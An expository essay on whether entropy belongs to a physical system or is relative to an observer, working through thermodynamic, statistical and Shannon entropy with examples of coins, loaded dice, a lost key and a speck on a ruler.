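# Is Entropy a Property of a System or Relative to an Observer?

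## What entropy measures and what it could be relative to

Physicists, chemists and engineers use entropy to work out which changes a body can undergo by itself and how much work an engine can draw from a supply of heat. Communication engineers use a quantity with the same name and almost the same formula to work out how far they can compress a message. The physical quantity came from the study of steam engines in the nineteenth century, and the communication engineers' quantity came from telephone research in the 1940s. The two are connected in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how large bodies behave from the motions of their molecules. There the entropy of a gas depends on how many molecular arrangements fit what someone has measured, and the physicist Binney (2026) calls entropy in general "a measure of missing information". The phrase is apt, but it raises a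 difficulty, because information is missing from somebody's knowledge, whereas a flask of hydrogen seems to have its entropy whether or not anyone is there to observe it.

### Heat and the counting of microstates

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy in 1865 through a rule for changes. When a small amount of heat dQ enters a body reversibly at absolute temperature T, the body's entropy S changes by

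dS = dQ / T

If 600 joules of heat enter a system reversibly at 300 kelvin, its entropy rises by 2 joules per kelvin. "Reversibly" means that an infinitesimal change in the outside conditions would make the process run backward along the same path. The sum of dQ/T is the same along every reversible path between two given states, so entropy, like energy, is a property of the system's state and doesn't depend on how the system reached it. Landsman (2026) recounts in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* that Clausius built the word from the Greek for "transformation" and deliberately made it resemble "energy".

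The definition of this thermodynamic entropy involves no probabilities. Frigg and Werndl (2011) stress this in *Entropy* and add that disorder and randomness have no place in thermodynamics either. To measure this entropy, an experimenter needs a thermometer, a way to measure heat, and a reference state. If any entropy belongs to the body alone, this looks like the best candidate, although someone still has to decide that temperature, pressure and volume describe the state well enough.

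Physicists calculate the entropy change in an irreversible process by using a reversible process with the same start and end states. Suppose one mole of an ideal gas rushes from one half of an insulated box into the other half, which is empty. The entropy rises even though no heat enters. To calculate the increase, physicists consider a slow expansion between the same two states, in which the gas pushes a piston while a heat bath keeps its temperature constant. The heat that flows in, divided by the temperature T, is R ln 2, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin, where R is the gas constant and ln is the natural logarithm.

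The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann reached the same number by counting. A microstate is a complete description of a system: for a simple gas, the position and momentum of every molecule, which takes six numbers apiece. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that share the same values of a few large-scale quantities, or macrovariables, such as volume and energy. The Boltzmann entropy of a macrostate is

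S = k log W

where W is the number of microstates in it (or their volume, when they form a continuum), the logarithm is natural, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The formula stands on Boltzmann's tombstone, though by Landsman's account it was Max Planck who first put it in this simple form. In the box, each of the N molecules ends up with twice as much room, so W grows by a factor of 2 for every molecule, or 2ᴺ altogether, and the entropy grows by Nk ln 2. For one mole that is R ln 2 again.

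The logarithm makes the entropies of separate systems add, as heat and volume do and as Clausius's definition requires. Any microstate of one flask of gas can occur with any microstate of another, separate flask, so the pair has W₁ × W₂ microstates. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so two equal flasks have twice the entropy of one. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) makes the same point with relays, switches that are either open or closed. One relay has two positions and three relays have eight, but we would like to say that three relays hold three times as much information as one. Base-2 logarithms give this result, with log₂ 2 = 1 bit for one relay and log₂ 8 = 3 bits for three.

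W treats all the microstates in a macrostate alike. The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs allowed them to have different probabilities p, and the Gibbs entropy is

S = −k Σ p log p

with one term in the sum for each microstate. If W microstates are equally probable, each p is 1/W and the formula shrinks back to k log W. The quantum counterpart is the von Neumann entropy, which applies the same formula to the probabilities in a quantum state's density operator and is zero for a fully specified state.

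### Uncertainty in bits

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, wanted a number for how uncertain someone is about which of several events will occur. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked three things of it. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely events, it should grow with their number. And it should come out the same whether one treats a choice as a single step or as two successive steps, with the second step counting only in proportion to how often it occurs. Up to the choice of a unit, only one formula passes:

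H = −Σ p log p

Since −log p equals log(1/p), which is large when an event is improbable, H is the average surprise of the outcome. It is zero when one event is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n events are equally likely. Shannon knew the expression from statistical mechanics and took the name from there. In an anecdote that Landsman repeats, the mathematician John von Neumann recommended the name to Shannon, partly because nobody really knows what entropy is, so whoever uses the word wins the argument. Shannon thought the definition's real justification was what one could do with it, and did not rely on the uniqueness theorem.

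An example will be useful from here on. A cat is in one of five rooms of a house, and its owner, who knows its habits, gives the rooms these probabilities:

| Room | Floor | p | log₂(1/p) | p × log₂(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | ground | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Hall | ground | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Bedroom | upper | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Study | upper | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Bathroom | upper | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |

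The last column adds up to 2.25 bits. If the owner records the cat's room in a diary each day for 1,000 days, and each day is independent of the others, there are 5¹⁰⁰⁰ possible diaries, or about 2²³²². Nearly all the probability falls on a much smaller set of roughly 2²²⁵⁰. Shannon proved that this holds for long sequences in general, so H is also the logarithm of a count. Here it is about the base-2 logarithm of the number of diaries in the smaller set, divided by the number of days.

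Now suppose the owner has only a motion sensor on each floor. A partition divides the possible states into the outcomes that a given measurement can tell apart. The rooms form a fine partition and the floors a coarse one, and passing from rooms to floors is called coarse-graining. Each floor has probability 1/2, so the entropy of the floors is 1 bit. Within the ground floor, the two rooms are equally likely, so the entropy is also 1 bit. Within the upper floor, the rooms have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. The average within a floor is therefore 1.25 bits, and adding the 1 bit for the floors gives 2.25 bits, the entropy of the rooms.

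Under Shannon's grouping rule, the entropy of a fine partition equals the entropy of the coarse one plus the average entropy inside its cells. This is his third requirement in another form. Frigg and Werndl report that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi doubted whether a measure of information has to obey it. Rényi kept only the weaker requirement that entropies of independent events add, and obtained a family of entropies that includes Shannon's.

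The 1.25 bits are a conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing (here, the room) once another (the floor) is known. Shannon showed that knowing one thing never increases the uncertainty about another on average, but a particular finding can increase it. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of the kitchen, and divides the remaining 10 per cent evenly among the other four rooms, has 0.67 bits of uncertainty, which rises to 2 bits if the kitchen turns out to be empty.

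Macrostates are the cells of a partition too. A physicist who has read the gauges knows which cell the gas is in, but not which microstate within it. If the W microstates in that cell are equally probable, the remaining uncertainty is k log W. Weaver, in an introduction to Shannon's theory, traces this idea to an 1894 remark by Boltzmann, who related entropy to the alternatives still open to a system after someone has recorded everything observable about it on the large scale. One bit of uncertainty corresponds to an entropy of k ln 2, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. John Baez's *What Is Entropy?* sets out to explain why hydrogen at room temperature and pressure has about 23 unknown bits per molecule, which comes to roughly 130 joules per kelvin for two grams of the gas.

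Comparing two sets of probabilities takes one more quantity. A visitor who knows nothing about the cat gives every room 1/5 and so has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of uncertainty. The relative entropy

Σ p log(p/q)

measures how far a distribution p departs from a reference distribution q. With the owner's probabilities as p and the visitor's as q it is 0.07 bits, the difference between 2.32 and 2.25. Exchanging p and q gives 0.08, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and it becomes infinite if q rules out a room that p allows. (Shannon used the term "relative entropy" for something else, the ratio of an entropy to its largest possible value.) Landsman regards Shannon's entropy as a special case of the relative kind, one in which the reference distribution is uniform. On that view even H contains a comparison, though the formula does not show it.

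### Three kinds of dependence

Someone who calls entropy subjective may be making any of three claims.

One is that entropy depends on which outcomes are distinguished. The owner's probabilities give 2.25 bits by rooms and 1 bit by floors, and neither figure is more correct. In Balian's *Information in statistical physics*, a physicist picks a set of "relevant variables", and each set has its own entropy, which is the information missing at the microscopic level when only those variables are known. A single body therefore has many entropies. Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2026), in *Coarse-Grained Quantum Thermodynamics*, study thermodynamic quantities in quantum systems when the instruments have limited precision. They find that the coarse-grained quantities often lead to different conclusions from the fine-grained ones, although their subtitle refers to "observation-independent laws".

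Another claim is that entropy depends on the probabilities someone assigns. The owner and the visitor agree on the list of rooms, but their entropies still differ by 0.07 bits. How far this makes entropy relative to an observer depends on what probabilities are, and Frigg and Werndl distinguish two cases. If the source of the messages is itself random, with definite chances, a rational receiver should adopt those chances as degrees of belief, and the entropy then measures an objective property of the source. If the source is not random, the probabilities express only the receiver's beliefs. Even then, philosophers disagree about whether the same evidence permits more than one rational set of beliefs. Balian calls probabilities "inter-subjective" because they describe what observers know, but two observers in the same conditions will assign the same ones.

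The remaining claim is that entropy is relative to the operations someone can perform. James Clerk Maxwell described dissipated energy as energy "we cannot lay hold of and direct at pleasure", and thought that a being able to manipulate single molecules would not distinguish heat from work as we do. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, trace this idea from Maxwell to the philosopher Wayne Myrvold, who calls such quantities "means-relative". On this view, heat, work and entropy are defined by the physical means available to an agent, whatever the agent believes. Knowledge and means don't always go together. A screen that showed the position of every molecule would be of little use to someone whose only tool was a piston, and an automatic valve has means without having any beliefs.

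The claim that entropy is relative to what an observer knows is easy to confuse with the claim that it is relative to what an experimenter can control, perhaps because the two differ less often than one might expect. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, gives the W in Boltzmann's formula a "subjective" reading, as a measure of our ignorance of the true microstate when we know only the macrovariables, and an "objective" reading, as a measure of how much control an experimenter has over the microstate when he can manipulate only those macrovariables. The readings agree because Jaynes's experimenter measures and controls the same few quantities. They would differ for an experimenter who could measure more than he could control.

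### Relative, subjective, objective

A passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the ground, and it has no value without a reference. Yet her velocity is not a matter of opinion. Anyone who says it is 25 relative to the ground is wrong, and a radar gun beside the track will show the error.

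From here on, a quantity is relative if it has a value only once something else is specified, such as a reference frame, a partition or a list of operations. It is subjective if its value depends on what somebody believes, so that two people can specify all the same things and give different values without either being wrong. It is objective if the facts determine its value once everything it is relative to has been specified. Velocity is both relative and objective, and Robertson and Prunkl argue that thermodynamics can be too.

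By these definitions, entropy is relative if it depends on a partition or a set of operations. Dependence on probabilities makes it subjective only if the probabilities are beliefs on which reasonable people may differ. Robertson and Prunkl also note a different worry, which can arise even when people agree. The worry is that a physical theory might refer to minds at all, and perhaps only to minds with human senses and hands. They call a theory with that last defect "anthropocentric".

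### The positions

Jaynes held that both thermodynamic and statistical entropy are "anthropomorphic". *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* describes how his programme derived the Boltzmann, Gibbs and Shannon entropies from a single logic of inference. Robertson and Prunkl quote the physicist Seth Lloyd, who is blunter: "entropy is the information we don't have, and is therefore subjective".

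The philosopher David Albert finds this absurd, and asks how our ignorance could make milk dissolve in coffee. The chemist Kenneth Denbigh and his co-author Jonathan Denbigh feared that if entropy turned out to depend on human ignorance, the objectivity of science as a whole would suffer.

Balian takes an intermediate position. In his view, the probabilities describe observers' knowledge, but the equations of motion belong to the system alone. In a body with very many molecules, many large-scale quantities also have such sharply peaked distributions that predictions about them become objective statements about a single object.

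Myrvold, and later Robertson and Prunkl, take entropy to be relative to what an agent can do but deny that this makes it subjective. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, consider the choice between "objective" and "subjective" too coarse. They would sort thermodynamic concepts into more categories, including epistemic, relational and means-relative. They also doubt that objective quantum probabilities would remove the worry about subjectivity, since they think it never came from the probabilities.

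## A coin and a die

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy if heads and tails are the only outcomes that count. In *What is information?*, the physicist Adami (2016) keeps the same coin but has the players also record which of four compass quadrants its face is turned toward. That makes 2 × 4 = 8 outcomes, such as "tails, quadrant II", and the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Players with better instruments could distinguish N angles, for an entropy of log₂(2 × N). They could also measure the coin's temperature, since a coin thrown high lands harder and warms up slightly more than one tossed gently. With M distinguishable temperatures, the entropy becomes log₂(2 × N × M), which is 12.8 bits for 360 angles and 10 temperatures. The players could go on to record the states of the coin's molecules, atoms and quarks.

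Adami concludes that a physical object has no entropy until someone specifies which of its states count. A reviewer of the article then pointed him to Jaynes, who had already called entropy a property of "the particular experiments you or I choose to perform".

All these figures assume that every combination of face, angle and temperature is equally probable, which is unlikely for real tosses. If someone's habitual flick leaves the face in quadrant I half the time and in each of the other quadrants a sixth of the time, the quadrants contribute 1.79 bits instead of 2.

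The same caution applies to an example in an earlier article, *The Physics of Information* (Adami, 2004), of a detector that registers only whether something is present. The detector has two possible readings, so nobody can have more than 1 bit of uncertainty about the reading, however complicated the object is. Adami infers that the maximal uncertainty belongs to the measuring device and not to the object. That is right for the maximum, but the actual entropy also depends on how probable each reading is. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the object is there has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the reading.

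### Has anything about the coin become subjective?

A mathematician might object that the game with quadrants merely replaces one random variable with another. A random variable is a quantity that takes each of its possible values with some probability. The face of the coin is one random variable, and the face together with the quadrant is another. Each has a definite entropy, and the figures of 1 bit and 3 bits don't conflict because they are the entropies of different variables.

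The objection succeeds in the sense of "subjective" defined earlier. Two players who agree on the outcomes and their probabilities will calculate the same entropy, and players of different games can convert between their results using the grouping rule, by which 1 bit for the face plus 2 bits for the quadrant makes 3 bits. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) defend the Boltzmann entropy along similar lines in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*. They admit that the definition has a human element, because physicists have some freedom in deciding which microstates look alike on the large scale. But once physicists have decided, the entropy is an objective answer to a question that happens to interest human beings.

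Adami could accept most of this, since he too defines Shannon's entropy for random variables, not physical objects. But anyone who makes this objection has to give up the phrase "the entropy of the coin", because many random variables describe one coin and nothing about the coin determines which one to use.

Perhaps something outside the coin can settle which features count, without anybody choosing them. *Relative information at the foundation of physics* (2013) argues that this happens with a gas. When another physical system interacts with the gas, only some of the gas's variables affect that system, and the form of the interaction determines which. Similarly, if a machine opens a gate whenever a coin lands heads up, the face affects the gate and the quadrant doesn't, even if nobody knows the machine exists. The entropy is still relative, because a different machine would respond to different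 features of the coin, but it doesn't depend on anybody's opinion.

### A die that never shows six

Someone has secretly loaded a die so that it never shows six, while the other five faces are still equally likely. A player who doesn't know this gives each face a probability of 1/6 and has log₂ 6, or 2.585, bits of uncertainty about the next throw. A player who knows about the loading has log₂ 5, or 2.322, bits, which is 0.263 bits less.

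The coin players disagreed about which outcomes to record. The dice players agree on the six outcomes and differ only in the probabilities they assign, so it is harder to say that they are talking about different things. They are predicting the same throw, and over a long series of throws, one player's probabilities will fit the results better than the other's.

The uninformed player can learn from the throws that the die is loaded. In Adami's account, he grows suspicious after about twenty throws without a six, which would happen with a fair die only 2.6 per cent of the time. How suspicious he should be depends on what he thought beforehand. If he thought that one die in a thousand was loaded in this way, Bayes's rule for updating probabilities now gives a 4 per cent probability that this one is. If he thought it was one in ten, the probability is 81 per cent. His entropy for the next throw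 is 2.58 bits in the first case and 2.45 in the second. Two players can therefore reason correctly from the same twenty throws and still assign different entropies to the next one. Unless some rule determines their starting opinions, these entropies are fully subjective. The difference shrinks with more evidence, and after a hundred throws without a six, both players would be practically certain that the die is loaded.

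Adami expects readers to object that a die that never shows six has an entropy of log 5 no matter what anyone believes. He answers that physical objects have no intrinsic uncertainty. In the online discussion *Isn't entropy a property of the system, not the observer?*, one participant takes Adami's side and compares entropy to our ignorance of next week's lottery numbers, which is a fact about us as well as the lottery balls.

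However, the protest has support from communication theory. Timpson (2002), in *On a Supposed Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shannon Information in Quantum Mechanics*, stresses that Shannon's quantity, H, characterises the source of the messages. Long messages from that source can be compressed to H bits per symbol, but no further. A die thrown repeatedly is a source in this sense. Timpson adds the condition that the probabilities in the formula must correctly describe the source. Working out what happens when they don't will show how much truth there is in the protest.

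### What a wrong belief costs

An efficient code uses short codewords for common outcomes and long ones for rare outcomes. The best length for an outcome of probability q is log₂(1/q) bits. (This is seldom a whole number, but a code for long blocks of throws can come as close to it on average as one likes.) Suppose someone designs a code for the probabilities q when the outcomes really occur with probabilities p. Since log(1/q) = log(1/p) + log(p/q), the average length of a codeword is

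Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the source. The second is the relative entropy, which is never negative and is zero only when q and p are the same. It is the average number of extra bits per throw due to the wrong belief.

The uninformed player uses log₂ 6 bits for every face, so he needs 2,585 bits to record 1,000 throws. The informed player needs 2,322. The uninformed player wastes the other 263 bits because his code leaves room for sequences containing sixes, which never occur.

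One can also measure the cost in money. Suppose a bookmaker who thinks the die is fair pays out six times the stake on whichever face comes up. On each throw, the uninformed player spreads all his money evenly over the six faces and gets back what he staked. The informed player spreads hers evenly over the first five. One of her bets always wins and returns 6/5 of her total stake, so her money doubles about every four throws. The rate is log₂(6/5) doublings per throw, or 0.263 again.

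Overconfidence can do far more harm than ignorance. If the die is fair but a player is certain that it never shows six, her code has no codeword for a six, and if she bets everything on the other five faces, she is ruined the first time a six turns up. In both cases the relative entropy is infinite. She can avoid this by giving a six a small probability. If she gives it 1/1,000 and the die never shows one, she wastes only about 0.0014 bits per throw.

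Now add a third player, who has heard that the die is loaded but has the wrong idea of how. He thinks it shows six half the time. With the die that never shows six, the three players compare as follows:

| Belief | Entropy of the belief (bits) | Average code length per throw (bits) | Cost of the wrong belief (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never six, other faces 1/5 each | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Every face 1/6 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0.26 |
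| Six 1/2, other faces 1/10 each | 2.16 | 3.32 | 1.00 |

The third player has the lowest entropy and makes the worst predictions. Adami describes entropy as a number for how much isn't known, but that description fails for this player. The entropy of his probabilities measures how unsure he is, and he is unsure about the wrong things. The two columns match for the uninformed player only because he gives every face the same probability, so every face corresponds to the same number of bits.

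The objection that the loaded die has an entropy of log 5 is therefore largely right about long series of throws. A player's beliefs determine how far the average code length is above log₂ 5 bits, but no belief can bring it below that. Goldstein and colleagues make a related point against entropies that consist of someone's beliefs, asking what happens to such an entropy if the believer is irrational or has miscalculated. In their view, anyone who replies that only rational beliefs count has conceded that there is a correct distribution, and then it hardly matters whether anybody believes it.

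But log 5 isn't a property of the die alone. It also depends on how people throw the die and what they may use to predict the result. Adami mentions that someone who knew a coin's starting position and the forces on it could calculate roughly how it will land, and that a group of physics students used a similar method on roulette wheels in the late 1970s. With a fast camera and a computer beside the dice table, someone could predict this same die correctly more than one time in five. For predictions that use the camera, the source has an entropy below log 5. Or suppose the die has already landed under a cup. Someone who has peeked has no uncertainty, while the informed player who hasn't peeked still has log 5. So log 5 is the entropy of the result given an ordinary throw and no view of it. It is relative to those conditions, but objective insofar as the throws have stable frequencies, whereas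 the uninformed player's log 6 depends on his beliefs.

### The key that was not in the pocket

Learning the truth about the die lowered the uninformed player's entropy, but a single true observation can also raise entropy, as finding the kitchen empty did for someone who was almost sure the cat was there. Adami takes a more extreme example from the physicist Asher Peres. A key is in its owner's pocket with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is equally likely to be in any of 100 other places.

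The owner's uncertainty has two parts. Whether the key is in the pocket accounts for 0.47 bits. If it isn't there, log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits remain, but that happens only a tenth of the time, so it adds 0.66 bits. The total is 1.13 bits. The owner now checks the pocket.

| Result | Probability | Entropy afterwards (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) | Relative entropy of new from old probabilities (bits) |
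|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key found | 0.9 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Pocket empty | 0.1 | 6.64 | −5.51 | 3.32 |
| Average | | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

On average, the search reduces the uncertainty by 0.47 bits, which is the uncertainty about whether the key was in the pocket. One time in ten, though, it raises the uncertainty almost sixfold. Adami says that the entropy of the key's location has not really gone up. The 6.64 bits are the uncertainty given that the pocket is empty, and only the average over both results must fall. He grants that this is little comfort to the owner, who may search only once.

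The last two columns measure how much the owner has learnt in two ways. If information is a fall in entropy, finding the pocket empty gives minus 5.5 bits, which is odd, because the owner has ruled out a place and forgotten nothing. The relative entropy between the new and the old probabilities is never negative, and it is largest for the surprising result. The two measures have the same average, so a theory of long series of messages can use either, but for a single observation they can differ even in sign.

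An observer can assign the right probabilities and still get the wrong thermodynamic entropy, because an average over possible cases may match none of them. Goldstein and colleagues imagine an isolated room in which a mechanism tosses a coin and switches on a battery-powered heater for only one of the two results. Suppose ten minutes of heating would raise the room's entropy by 10 joules per kelvin. An observer outside gives each case a probability of 1/2, and the Gibbs entropy of that distribution is 5 joules per kelvin above the starting value, plus a tiny k ln 2 for the unknown toss. But the room's thermodynamic entropy has risen either by 10 joules per kelvin or not at all.

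A follower of Jaynes could answer that thermodynamic entropy presupposes known macrovariables, and that an observer who doesn't even know the temperature hasn't yet specified the macrostate. This seems fair, but it means that an observer's total uncertainty about the microstate is not, in general, the thermodynamic entropy. One has to fix the values of the right macrovariables first, and in this example those values are facts about the room, whether or not the observer knows them.

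### Is information any more real?

Adami ends his discussion of the die by writing that "Information, you see, is real", whereas entropy is in the eye of the beholder. By information he means a difference between entropies, such as the 0.263 bits between log 6 and log 5. He argues that nobody can establish the exact entropy of a physical object, because finding the exact probabilities would take infinitely many trials, so he advises readers to consider only differences. The review *Researchers in an Entropy Wonderland* (2017) argues the reverse, that information is subjective and Shannon's entropy is objective. The disagreement is partly about words, since the review uses "information" to mean the message itself.

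The difference between two numbers can be more robust than the numbers themselves. The height of a floor depends on whether one measures from the street or from sea level, but the distance between two floors doesn't, because the choice of zero cancels. If information is more real than entropy, the choices behind entropy should cancel in the same way.

The choice of probabilities does not cancel when one entropy is subtracted from another. Only a player who started from 1/6 for each face gains 0.263 bits by discovering how the die is loaded. The informed player gains nothing from the same throws. For the player who expected a six half the time, entropy rises from 2.16 bits to 2.32 when he learns the truth, so by subtraction he has lost information.

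Polettini and Vedovato (2013), in *Of dice and men. Subjective priors, gauge invariance, and nonequilibrium thermodynamics*, give an example in which the outcomes and the probabilities both change. Someone paints a fair die with one red face, one green, one blue and three yellow. A very short-sighted player sees only spots of colour, mistakes the die for a tetrahedron and gives each colour a probability of 1/4. But yellow comes up half the time. As the throws accumulate, this player's entropy for the colours falls from 2 bits to 1.79, so the player gains 0.21 bits of information. A player with good eyesight, who expected every face equally often, learns nothing from the throws.

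Polettini and Vedovato then look for a quantity that doesn't depend on the observer. For systems in contact with a heat bath, they find that the entropy and even its rate of change depend on the choice of reference probabilities. But a different choice shifts the calculated heat flow divided by temperature by the same amount as the rate of entropy change, so the difference between the two, called the entropy production, is the same for every choice. The second law requires the entropy production to be non-negative.

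Adami measures what someone knows by how far their entropy lies below the maximum, which is log N for N possible states. He starts from the maximum because a person who knows nothing else should treat the states as equally probable (a special case of the maximum entropy principle). This standard starting point removes the dependence on prior opinion only once someone has listed the states. Yellow has a probability of a quarter if the four colours are equally probable, but a half if the six faces are.

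Adami also defines information as the entropy that two systems share, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair. Suppose a camera reads a fair coin and gets the face wrong once in ten tosses, equally often for heads and for tails. The coin and the camera's reading each have 1 bit of entropy and the pair has 1.47, so they share 0.53 bits. This number describes a correlation between two physical things and would be the same if nobody ever looked at the camera, so it is reasonable to call this information real. But the frequencies that determine the 0.53 bits also determine the two entropies of 1 bit, so those entropies are just as real.

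Differences in entropy do depend less on the choice of outcomes than entropy itself does. In the simple game, a player who sees that the coin has landed heads goes from 1 bit to 0. In the game with quadrants, a player who sees only the face goes from 3 bits to 2, so both players gain 1 bit. Dividing the compass into 360 degrees instead of four quadrants adds 6.5 bits to the entropy both before and after the player looks, so the gain is still 1 bit. A player who cared only about the direction would gain nothing, because the face and the direction are independent in a fair toss. How much someone learns therefore depends on what they want to know and what they look at, but not on how finely they divide details that the observation gives no information about.

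## A length measured ever more finely

The coin had more entropy each time the players recorded another of its features. If this refinement ended at a partition that separates every possible state, there would be a good case for calling the entropy over that partition a property of the system. A position on a line is the simplest case in which the refinement never ends.

A speck of dust lies somewhere along a one-metre ruler, and every position is equally likely. Someone who can tell apart eighths of a metre has 8 equally likely outcomes to consider, or 3 bits of uncertainty. At a resolution of 1/1,024 of a metre, the uncertainty is 10 bits. Each halving of the intervals adds 1 bit, and a continuous line can be halved any number of times, so the entropy has no upper limit. Every real detector has a finite resolution, even a mercury thermometer with its continuous column, so Adami would use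 only the discrete formula for real measurements.

The speck might instead be more likely to lie towards the right-hand end, with a probability density of 2x at x metres from the left. The entropy is then 2.73 bits for the eighths and 9.72 bits for the finer marks. It still grows without limit as the marks get finer, but it stays about 0.28 bits below the entropy of the even spread. So subtracting the part that grows without limit may leave a useful finite quantity.

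### Units and variables

Shannon approached continuous signals by dividing the continuum into many small regions and letting the regions shrink. For the entropy itself he put an integral in place of the sum:

−∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p(x) is a density, or probability per unit of length, and the result is the differential entropy. If the speck's position is spread evenly over a length L, the density is 1/L and the formula gives log L. For a length of one metre, the differential entropy is 0 bits in metres (L = 1), 6.64 bits in centimetres (L = 100) and −9.97 bits in kilometres (L = 0.001), although an ordinary Shannon entropy can never be negative. Choosing a unit amounts to choosing a resolution, since 6.64 bits is also the ordinary entropy of the speck's position on a ruler with 100 one-centimetre cells.

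Agreeing to measure in metres could avoid this problem, but the entropy also depends on which quantity is recorded. Suppose someone records the square of the speck's distance from the left end. The square and the distance contain the same information, because each can be calculated from the other, yet the differential entropy of the square is about −0.44 bits. A short interval dx at distance x becomes an interval 2x dx on the new scale, so the entropy changes by the average of log₂(2x), which is 1 − 1/ln 2. Equal steps in the square correspond to unequal steps along the ruler. The first eighth of the new scale covers 35 centimetres of the ruler and the last eighth only 6.5.

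Shannon knew that the formula measures randomness relative to a coordinate system. This mattered little for his theory, because the rate at which a channel transmits information is a difference between two such entropies, and their dependence on the coordinates cancels. But the entropy of a single distribution still depends on the coordinates chosen.

### Jaynes's reference measure

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, objects that nobody ever derived the integral formula. Shannon's uniqueness theorem covers only discrete outcomes, so Jaynes starts from those. Place n points on the line so that a short interval dx near x contains n·m(x)·dx of them, where m(x) describes how densely the points lie. Each point near x then has probability p(x)/(n·m(x)), and for large n the ordinary entropy of the points is

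log n − ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/m(x)] dx

The first term grows without limit as the number of points increases. Jaynes keeps only the second term, including its minus sign, as the entropy of a continuous distribution. A change of units or variable multiplies p and m by the same factor, so neither their ratio nor the entropy changes. This correction is called the limiting density of discrete points, and the new quantity is the negative of the relative entropy of p from m.

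If the reference points are evenly spaced along the metre, the even distribution has an entropy of 0 and the lopsided one has −0.28 bits, whether distance is expressed in metres, centimetres or squared distance. If the points are evenly spaced in the square of the distance, the even distribution has −0.44 bits, again in every description. The discrepancy remains, but it now comes from an explicit choice of m rather than from the notation.

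Jaynes concedes that the conclusions depend on the choice of m and calls this the shortcoming of the maximum entropy principle until then. If someone knows only that x lies between two limits, the principle gives m itself as the probability distribution, so m describes "complete ignorance" of x. To find m, Jaynes asks which changes to a problem would make no difference to someone this ignorant of x.

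In one of his examples, two observers whose clocks run at different speeds want to estimate the rate of some random event, and neither knows anything about the time scale. Their numbers for the rate differ by a constant factor, but because they are equally ignorant, their distributions must have the same form. Only a density proportional to 1/rate meets this requirement. It gives the range from 0.1 to 1 per second the same weight as the range from 1 to 10. For a length of wholly unknown scale, the same rule gives a density proportional to 1/length, and for the square on that length it gives one proportional to 1/area, so starting from the length or the area leads to the same result. For the speck on the ruler, however, the known length of one metre supplies a scale. Indifference to shifts along the line is more natural there, and it gives an even density.

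The method makes m objective once someone has listed the changes that make no difference, and Jaynes claims no more than that. He says that "complete ignorance" is too vague to define a problem without such a list. Laplace gave equal weight to every value between 0 and 1 for an unknown probability of success. Jaynes's argument puts far more weight near 0 and 1, and he reinterprets Laplace's choice as describing the knowledge of someone who has already seen one success and one failure. Since the two mathematicians can mean different things by ignorance of a single number, a reference measure for a gas should be based on something other than ignorance.

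### Entropy as a comparison

Jaynes's formula fits Landsman's view that even Shannon's entropy contains a comparison with a uniform distribution, a view that his 2026 lectures extend to the von Neumann entropy. For N outcomes,

relative entropy from the uniform distribution = log N − H

With 1,024 cells, the lopsided speck gives 10 − 9.72 = 0.28 bits. As the cells shrink, both terms in the subtraction go to infinity, but their difference approaches a finite value. That is a good reason to regard the difference as the more basic quantity.

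In quantum mechanics, the uniform reference gives probability 1/d to each of d perfectly distinguishable states. If d is infinite, no such reference exists, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. Landsman points out that some of the more general operator algebras von Neumann studied have a uniform state even though they are infinite-dimensional. He suspects this delighted von Neumann.

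Relative entropy can also be interpreted in terms of frequencies, and then the physical process sometimes determines the reference, regardless of what anyone believes. If a process really scatters specks evenly along the ruler, the probability that a long series of N specks will match the lopsided distribution falls off roughly as 2^(−0.28N), which is a few chances in a billion for 100 specks. But this is still the entropy of one distribution relative to another, and it doesn't give the number of states the speck has.

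### Phase volume and Planck's constant

Mechanics has a stronger candidate for m. It describes a particle on a line by its position and momentum, and it measures a set of states by the area the set covers on a graph with these two axes. For many particles, the area becomes a many-dimensional volume called the phase volume. If the position x is replaced by x², the rules of mechanics pair the new variable with a new momentum, the old one divided by 2x. The position axis stretches by the same factor as the momentum axis shrinks, so the area stays the same and the 0.44-bit discrepancy does not arise. The laws of motion also preserve the area. But the area has a unit, the joule-second, so classical mechanics fixes the entropy only up to an added constant that depends on the size of the cells.

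Quantum mechanics sets the size. For example, an atom of helium-3 moves at up to 2,000 metres per second in a narrow tube one metre long, treated as a line. The atom's wave must fit a whole number of half-wavelengths into the tube, and a wave with n of them has a momentum of nh/2L, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and L is the length of the tube. If P is the largest momentum allowed, the number of possible waves is 2LP/h, or about 30 billion. Momenta run from −P to P, so the area in phase space is 2LP, and there is exactly one quantum state for each area h. The maximum entropy is log₂ of 30 billion, or 34.8 bits.

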